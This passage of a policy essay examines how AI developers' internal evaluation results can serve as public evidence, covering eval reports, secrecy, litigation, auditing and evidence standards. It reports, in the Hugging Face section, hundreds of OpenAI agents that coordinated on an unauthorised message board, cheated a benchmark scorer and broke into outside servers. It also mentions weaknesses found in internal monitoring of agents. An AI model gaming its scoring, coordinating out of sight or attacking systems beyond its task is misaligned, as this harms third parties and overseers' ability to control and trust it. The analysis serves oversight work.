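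Finally, Cotra argues that published evidence lets other people judge the evaluators' work. If an investigator visits a company and reports only a one-line verdict, readers can't distinguish a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and companies can hire whoever asks the fewest questions. METR has an interest in this argument, since it would be among the investigators invited in, but publishing the evidence would also expose its own mistakes.

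The essay is about evidence of serious risk, and the fictional team could follow it without publishing the contents of data mix B. Much of the case for secrecy is about recipes of that kind, so the two sides' demands conflict less than their tone suggests.

### Scores without an argument

Publishing test results achieves little if readers can't tell what they imply. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which reviews reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies gave results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the results led to that conclusion.

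The clearest case is OpenAI's testing of its o3 model on biology. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Such help would cross the company's high risk threshold, so by this account no model had crossed it yet. The published evidence came from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On three, o3 equalled or substantially outperformed human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning it was so easy that it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

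A reader who saw only the scores would probably guess that o3 had crossed the threshold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise. For instance, answering written questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than guiding a beginner through it. But the company gave no such reason, and it didn't say what score would have changed its mind. The four scores are compatible with either conclusion unless readers also have a rule linking a level of performance on these tests to a level of real help, and some evidence for that rule.

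A later system card partly answered the criticism. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as having reached the high threshold in biology and chemistry and applied the stronger safeguards this requires. The company called this a precaution and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice such help. The card no longer paired high scores with a reassuring conclusion, but it still didn't say which result would have settled the question either way. The wider complaint also applies to newer documents, including the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, whose figures on test awareness are hard to interpret.

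AI Lab Watch also found that elicitation made a large difference to scores. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a test of AI research skills, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

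The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains how a choice of method can matter this much. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that passes a task 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing it at least once in ten tries. Anthropic once planned to count at least one success in ten tries as a pass, because a model that sometimes succeeds can probably be improved until it usually does. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one a company has published could badly misjudge the risk. Stating the number of attempts takes almost no effort and doesn't reveal how to do the task. Stein-Perlman similarly thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

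### What METR could publish about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company behind SmolLM3. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some exercises were impossible to solve because of errors, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

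OpenAI let Cotra, a METR colleague and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It described about 1,200 agents that communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Only one or two agents were previously believed to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Legislators have good reason to care about the difference, because a rule designed for one misbehaving agent may do little against hundreds that cooperate.

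METR could not publish everything it saw, and there was much that it never looked at.

| | In METR's report | Not in METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' reasoning | Up to 30 verbatim snippets, plus paraphrases | The full text of about 1,300 transcripts |
| Method | An appendix describing the analysis | METR's prompts and code |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week | Earlier incidents in training, and the later break-in at OpenAI itself |
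| Questions | Seven, mainly on what the agents did and why | How training produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were any good |

OpenAI set the limit of 30 snippets to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR marked paraphrases with curly brackets and stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

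Cotra tells readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". This is fair for some of the findings, because the report describes the data and its gaps, and quotes agents explaining why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. But readers can't check the counts. METR had so much text that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Rechecking that work would require the transcripts, and ideally the prompts and code too.

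The investigation also shows that a partial record can easily mislead careful readers. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project. The fuller data showed them that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the cheating. They expanded and revised the report substantially after both return visits.

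On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed these incidents. The office asked because outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked a German website. METR's report could do little to answer these questions because its agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

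### Why developers keep results private

The most obvious reason to keep results private is to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can't interpret the fictional team's result, "B beat A", unless they know what the two mixes contain, and the contents of B are the trade secret. Ablations are expensive, and a competitor who can read the results gets them for free, including the failures to avoid. Patel and Han's findings come from tiny models, but they suggest that a good mix could be valuable.

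The secret part of an ablation is often also the informative part, so redacting it destroys the result. Safety results are different, because a rival learns little about how to build a model from the fact that it cheated on 34 percent of attempts. The agents' verbatim reasoning is a harder case, because a competitor might use it to train its own model or to work out how OpenAI trained the agents. That would explain the limit of 30 snippets, although the only reason METR gives is "IP". OpenAI also had METR replace part of an agent's name with "[big]" for the same stated reason.

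Some omissions are harder to defend as protecting trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no credit for disclosing the pay, location and labour protections of the people who produce training data, because it disclosed nothing about them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one AI company said that outside organisations had tested its model but that it preferred not to name them. OpenAI said in its own answer that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

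Security is a separate reason to keep results private, since a detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor may help the next attacker, whether human or machine. METR left out some of OpenAI's search terms because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. OpenAI also told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible for the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. These are sensible precautions with a dangerous model, but they prevent anyone from repeating the test.

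Publication can also spoil a test. If the fictional team released its 200 questions, they would probably end up in later training data, and a high score would no longer show much. Publishing a description of the scoring can also undermine a test. The agents in the Hugging Face attack read the paper on ExploitGym, came to believe that the scorer would apply a certain check, and planned their cheating around it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented that check. A developer can avoid much of this by publishing the results and a few sample questions and keeping the rest private, but then readers can't judge whether the hidden questions are any good.

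Developers also worry that outsiders will misread rough results. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some hacking tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so they don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves. A news story that quoted such a result without the explanation would frighten people for the wrong reason. The same could happen if an early checkpoint failed a test that the released model passes. This risk is a good reason to publish the test conditions with the results, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since the public also misunderstood the Hugging Face attack when it had less information.

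Confidentiality can improve the evidence. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test internal models and review non-public material for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) said the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The companies might not have granted that access if everything METR saw had become public.

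The terms vary even for one evaluator. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about the test (METR, 2026). Readers should trust that post somewhat less than one the company had no editorial control over, and they know to do so only because METR published the terms.

The need for access also puts pressure on the evaluator. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with companies. It knew that a harsh or embarrassing report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected its decisions during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but this pressure may lead an evaluator to leave out some of what a company would prefer to keep private, even when no one asks for a redaction.

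### Test records as exhibits in court

Lawsuits give companies a reason to avoid writing results down at all. In most US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a procedure called *discovery*. A plaintiff can then use an engineer's email warning of a danger to prove that the company knew about it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that unless the law requires companies to document dangers and exposes the documents to scrutiny, companies have an incentive not to look for problems or record them, because doing so can leave them worse off in court than companies that do not. They quote a 2016 guide for businesses from FindLaw, a legal information website, which warns that an opposing lawyer can use "cold hard facts" in company documents to win over a judge or jury. The guide gives the example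 of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. The engineer means to help the company, but the email may later incriminate it.

Their example from the courts is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981. A Ford Pinto had caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger. The plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to argue that the company had known the fuel system was weak before it sold the car. The appeal court upheld 3.5 million dollars in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and are added to compensation for the injury.

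Ford's engineers had run those tests for internal purposes, much as AI developers do. Yet the results strongly influenced a public decision, partly because the trial let the plaintiffs obtain the original documents and question the people who understood them, which outsiders usually can't do. The plaintiffs also had a narrower point to prove, since showing what a company knew doesn't require a precise or unbiased estimate of the danger. A short message saying that a checkpoint gave a tester alarming instructions might be very damaging in a lawsuit, even if it were worthless for comparing two companies' products.

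The evidence that this incentive shapes AI companies' record-keeping is indirect. The FindLaw guide addresses businesses in general, the Ford case is decades old, and Casper and colleagues don't show that any AI developer has suppressed a record for legal reasons. Haste is enough to explain the fictional team's three-line message. The Ford case also gives companies only limited reason for silence, because the jury punished Ford for selling the car despite what it knew, and a company that finds a danger and fixes it has a much stronger defense. Still, cautious lawyers usually prefer fewer alarming documents, and staff who have heard this from them may report a worrying result by phone rather than in writing.

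Casper and colleagues think mandatory documentation would reverse the incentive. If every developer had to keep records that courts and the public could examine, a company with thin or careless records would look worse than its competitors. This argument is part of their wider case for rules designed to produce evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the line between private and shareable information can be for staff who work with outside evaluators. Around the start of the month, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the attack. Wang was a programme manager.

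OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and called the matter a "breach of trust". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations. OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

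The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He received no further details and replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems' behaviour can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

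In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news outlet or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access.

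Neither account is detailed enough for an outsider to say who is right. Only Korbak says OpenAI gave communication with METR as the reason, and the complaint about Wang seems unrelated to evaluators. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing employees or the sensitive information. But its public statements don't identify the rule or the information, so remaining staff can't use those statements to work out what they may tell METR.

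The quality of outside reports depends partly on employees' willingness to speak. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on requests to OpenAI and on conversations with nine researchers, whom they found forthcoming. Employees who fear for their jobs will probably volunteer less, and the evaluator may never find out what it missed. The three researchers, who are parties to the dispute, reported that colleagues had already become afraid to speak. OpenAI's relationship with METR did not visibly end. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood researcher found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents, though much of that work may have taken place before the dismissals.

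### Whether partial publication informs or misleads

Few people on either side expect a developer to publish everything or nothing. Cotra accepts redactions, and developers publish system cards. The two sides disagree about what a reader can safely conclude from a document with parts missing. That depends on whether the reader knows that parts are missing and why.

Suppose a company tests a model for some dangerous skill, and experience suggests a 30 percent chance that the result will be worrying. The company always publishes a reassuring result and never publishes a worrying one. The system card doesn't mention the skill. If b is the 30 percent and q is the probability, in the reader's opinion, that the company ran the test at all, then the chance that the model would give a worrying result is now

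b / (1 − q × (1 − b))

If a company publishes only reassuring results, a reader who knows that it ran a test can be certain that a missing result was worrying. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the company ran the test should raise an initial estimate of 30 percent to 46 percent. A reader who has never heard of the test won't notice the omission and will stay at 30 percent. The same document is therefore informative to an expert but misleading to a legislator who doesn't know which results to expect.

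Legitimate secrets also make silence harder to interpret, which helps a company that wants to hide bad results. Suppose readers know that the company ran the test, but the company withholds half of its reassuring results to protect trade secrets, as well as all of its bad ones. There is then a 46 percent chance that a missing result is bad. If the company withheld only bad results, readers could be certain that it was.

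By this reasoning, METR's report is a comparatively good example of partial publication. Readers know the dates and questions it covered, which snippets the investigators paraphrased, and usually why something is missing. The o3 biology results are a worse example because OpenAI published the scores but neither included nor described the step from the scores to the conclusion.

Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary measures. They argue that companies can deceive by revealing only what makes them look good, and they point to Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A departing OpenAI researcher has also accused that company of suppressing research. OpenAI denies this and says that it has expanded its economic studies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher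 Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Developers who fear that the public will misread rough results agree that an incomplete record can mislead, but they conclude that they should publish less, and only after staff have checked and explained it. Casper and colleagues would take that choice away from developers by law. Cotra would rely more on scientific practice, in which investigators publish what they can and other researchers criticise it. This approach works best when someone can go back and ask for what is missing. METR corrected its reading of "PHASEONE" because OpenAI invited it back and gave it four times as many transcripts, an opportunity that readers of a system card don't get.

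## The view that only results checked by outsiders should count

Even if a developer published every score and test condition that Cotra asks for, it would still have chosen the tests and written the account itself. Some researchers conclude that no amount of documentation can make a company's own results evidence for the public, and that a result should count only after someone with no stake in it has tested or audited it.

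### Why a company's own account may not be enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing results isn't enough, because many facts about safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Readers of public documents usually can't tell exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Other industries have let companies check their own work, with poor results. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditors who see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as accountants do with a company's books. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, whereas Cotra would rather let them judge the evidence themselves. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if governments took the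 advice.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that the conflict of interest lies in the choice of test. Companies use evaluations as advertising for their models, as a proposed way of governing AI, and as evidence for or against regulation. In older industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that with AI, the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the standard. Since there is no agreed test, a company can pick one that suits it and report the result honestly. The essay draws on history and companies' public statements, so it explains how a conflict of interest could distort the evidence but does not measure how often this happens.

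The value of a reassuring report depends on how often its author would have been equally reassuring about a dangerous model. Let d be the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone reports on it, f the chance that the author reassures readers about a dangerous model, and s the chance that the author reassures them about a safe one. After a reassuring report, the chance of danger is

d × f / (d × f + (1 − d) × s)

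The table uses invented numbers, with d at 30 percent and s at 95 percent.

| Author of the reassuring report | f | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 60% | 21% |
| An outsider who depends on the developer | 40% | 15% |
| An independent outsider | 10% | 4% |

Better documentation can reduce f, because a company that has to show how it reached a result will find it harder to misstate that result. Documentation helps much less with tests the company decided not to run.

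The same reasoning counts against a strict rule that unchecked results are worthless. Suppose a developer would report a danger 40 percent of the time when the danger is real and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. If the chance that the model is dangerous was 30 percent beforehand, a report of danger raises it to 77 percent, even if no outsider has checked the result. Similarly, the jury in the Ford case could rely on the company's crash tests because Ford had no motive to make its own car look bad.

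It can be hard to tell which results an AI company has an interest in reporting. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking may invite regulation, but it also shows customers that the model is very capable. A policymaker should discount that report more heavily than an admission that a model deceives its users, which has little advertising value.

### Four grades of checking

An outside "check" of a result can be anything from a critical reading of a document to a new experiment. The table separates four grades of checking by what each can detect in an internal result.

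| Grade | What an outsider can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the company's report | Conclusions that don't follow from the scores, and missing test conditions | Wrong scores, and tests or checkpoints that the report omits |
| Inspecting the raw records | Scoring mistakes, the number of checkpoints compared, and test questions in the training data | Whatever nobody wrote down or the company held back |
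| Rerunning the test | Invented scores, undisclosed settings, and luck in how the model worded its answers | Luck in the choice of questions, and practice on questions of that type |
| Designing a new test | Luck in the old questions, and skill that disappears when the format changes | How the company got its own score, and why one model beat another |

AI Lab Watch noticed from the published report alone that OpenAI's o3 scores didn't support the company's conclusion. It would have needed the records to learn how many checkpoints the best score was chosen from. Inspectors depend on whoever supplies those records, as METR found in its August 2026 investigation when a larger set of transcripts changed its understanding of events.

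A rerun sounds like the most conclusive check, but it can faithfully repeat an error. For example, the fictional team's best score from 20 equally good checkpoints was about 4.3 points too high on average when the checkpoints' errors were correlated. Part of the excess arises because the winner happened to word its answers well that day, and part because the 200 questions happened to suit it. Call the variance from random wording r, and the variance from how well the questions suit a particular checkpoint q. Then

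expected excess on a rerun = original excess × q / (q + r)

If q and r are equal, the rerun will still be about 2.1 points too high. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, r is zero and the rerun will be the full 4.3 points too high. The outsider would then confirm the company's figure exactly, even though it overstates how well the model does on questions of that kind. With a fresh sample of questions from the same pool, the expected excess falls to zero.

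A new test has a different weakness, because a result that differs from the developer's is hard to interpret. METR's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6, for example, was much higher than Anthropic's, but the gap did not show that either had made a mistake. An outsider can also design a bad test, or one that the model recognises as a test.

None of these checks guarantees that the outsider is examining the right model. An evaluator might write a good new test and still have to take the company's word that the version it received is the one customers will use. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank whole audits by how much the auditor has to assume. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements.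 At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

### What outside evaluations have achieved so far

If outside checking deserves special weight, reports by outsiders should disclose more than developers' reports do about who did the work and on what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. They scored each report's coverage of nine topics from 0 (none) to 2 (full), but did not assess the quality of the testing.

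Only 3 of the 20 reports described how the company chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described the people hired to provide a human score for comparison. Seven stated what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. None specified what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model.

Independence doesn't guarantee that readers can assess a report, as the scores for individual reports show. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government AI institutes, and all seven scored 0 on selection, conflicts and contracts. The only three reports with any information on these matters came from developers. Across all nine matters, the outside reports averaged about 1.0 and the developers' reports about 0.8. The sample is small and stops in early 2025, and METR has since published the terms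 of some of its work.

Outside findings also need to prompt action. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

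They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 were taken up in public policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent may include findings that companies acted on, since a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would be counted as having done nothing. However, a fix that nobody can see is of little use to a legislator as evidence. The study also does not compare these findings with problems that companies discover themselves, which they may handle no better. The policy figure is perhaps a bigger problem for the strict view, because governments rarely acted on these results even though they came from outsiders.

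Stephen Casper, who also wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is an author of *Audit Cards*, *Frontier AI Auditing* and the Belfer study. The three support each other, but they don't show that three separate research groups agree.

### The White House accord and the Illinois audit law

US policy has moved towards outside checking since the summer of 2026, mostly through voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of protection:

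- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

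At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that none of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work.

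The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, an audit firm might have helped to design the controls it reviews, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

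These audits may also leave out internal test results. An auditor could truthfully report that a company monitors its models well without having checked a single benchmark score. A legislator who wants to cite one of the company's figures would need to know whether the auditor had checked it.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits start in 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company keeps its records, better than it suits test scores, because a model released after one audit might already have a successor by the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want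 every conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change.

Having a government do the checking doesn't guarantee independence either. The US government's testing centre for AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials recently began informally reporting to a White House office as well. An administration that has staked its reputation on the AI industry's success may not welcome bad news about the industry.

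### What outsiders can't easily do

The most practical objection to the strict view is that outsiders need a company's permission to test its private models. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that companies grant this access voluntarily, and that the time evaluators need often conflicts with the pressure to release quickly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and several OpenAI models as partnerships with the developer. The evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models. If only outside results counted, a company could keep a model's weaknesses out of public debate by refusing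 outsiders access.

Outsiders also know the system less well. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading developers, treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal testing "where appropriate". It says outsiders can confirm that a company's methods measure what they should and can contribute expertise the company lacks. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping the main role for themselves, but a company's engineers will usually know more about their model's behavior than someone who received it two weeks ago.

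This matters most for elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. Such a test is weak evidence of what an agent can do when it uses tools for hours. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which gives false reassurance about whether it is dangerous. If an outsider gets a model to complete a dangerous task, even with a clumsy test, then the model can do it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a better-equipped team would also fail. Outside evaluators don't always do worse, as METR's higher score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 shows, but their positive findings about dangerous skills are more reliable than their negative ones.

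Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are meant to address both problems. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team such access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Embedded evaluators can also observe a model as it develops during training, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They might therefore see which comparisons a team ran and discarded, which a later inspection could not recover if nobody kept a record.

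Closer access makes independence harder to preserve. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, be protected from retaliation, and have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. It would allow companies to redact findings only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security or intellectual property. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so readers of its findings would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's products.

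Even an embedded evaluator can rarely repeat a training comparison. The usual SmolLM3 ablation took about 288 chip-hours per run, so an outsider could repeat a two-run comparison with 576 chip-hours. A comparison at the model's full size would take two runs of 276,480 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. That excludes the repeat runs needed to measure chance differences between training runs. Only a large developer could pay for such a comparison on a model with a trillion parameters. The outsider would also need the two secret data mixes.

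A rule that only results checked by outsiders count would therefore permanently exclude most ablations, including those done honestly and carefully. The rule is much more workable for claims about a finished model, which outsiders can test without training anything.

### Internal audit as a middle course

The team in the accord's second layer resembles a bank's internal audit department. Internal auditors are employees, but they don't work on the projects they examine, and they normally report to the board so that the managers they criticise can't easily overrule them. They avoid several of the problems outsiders face because they have permanent access, know the systems, and can see data mixes that the company would never show to a competitor's supplier. They can also review decisions after they are made, so the fictional team could still adopt mix B in an afternoon.

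Auditors wouldn't have to repeat every comparison. Suppose a project includes 100 small comparisons, and 20 of them rest on a mistake that a rerun would expose. If the auditors rerun five at random, they have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. The ten training runs needed for those five comparisons would take 2,880 chip-hours at the SmolLM3 rate, or about 1 percent of the computation in the main run. Staff who know that any comparison may be reviewed also have a reason to keep better notes than three lines in a chat channel.

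However, the company still pays the auditors and can dismiss them. They may also share their colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for, and a random sample of past tests can't reveal a test that nobody thought to run. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whatever its reasons, an internal auditor there might hesitate to send the board an unwelcome finding.

Internal audit may make no visible difference to outsiders. A regulator who reads that "our internal audit team confirmed this result" is still reading the company's report, the weakest of the four grades. Internal audit becomes more useful if an external auditor chooses which comparisons to repeat, the internal team runs them on the company's own chips, and both receive the raw results. The external auditor would then not need the data mixes or a million dollars of computing, though it would have to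 trust that the internal team ran the comparisons it requested. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive full audit reports while the public gets a redacted version. If regulators received the internal auditors' reports on the same terms, they could compare the two accounts and question the people who wrote them.

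## The view that policy should not wait for research-grade evidence

A regulator who accepts only results that outsiders have checked will often have nothing to act on. Some researchers think regulators should sometimes act on weaker evidence. They argue that requiring strong evidence is itself a policy choice, because the existing rules stay in force while a government waits for proof, and companies that prefer those rules gain from the delay.

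### Who gains from a high bar

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to demanding a lot of it before passing rules that would help to collect it. One of their examples is California governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The companies that the bill would have regulated held many of the relevant test results.

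People who challenge AI systems in US courts face a similar problem, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). They need some evidence before a judge will order a company to hand over its documents, but they often can't get that evidence without the documents. As a result, many claims fail before trial.

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias describe the same cycle in research on digital technology. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of their 2025 article in *Science*, companies spend too little on safety research and obstruct access to their data, so independent scientists produce good evidence too slowly for governments to use. Weak regulation then gives companies even less reason to pay for the research.

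Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which panels of experts or affected people could set. If a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests, governments would need less evidence before trying out remedies. Companies would then have less to gain from secrecy. But the panels would have to distinguish obstruction from legitimate secrecy, or they would penalise a developer for protecting details such as the mix of data it trains on.

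### What tobacco and oil companies knew

The historical case against waiting rests largely on two industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of the veto, describes what companies in each knew and when.

Several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the mid-1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but stressed uncertainty about it in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. In 1998 the companies settled with the states for an estimated $200 billion or more over the next 25 years.

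In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

Casper and colleagues see a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in these cases, where an industry casts doubt on a risk and then says there is too little evidence to act. They quote statements about tobacco (1965), climate change (1990) and AI (2024) with the subjects removed, and the three are hard to tell apart. That comparison proves little, because someone with honest doubts would say much the same thing.

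Technology companies have faced similar accusations. *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* (Iyer, 2025) reports that New York's attorney general and 32 others sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had ignored its own research on harm to young people and hidden it from the public.

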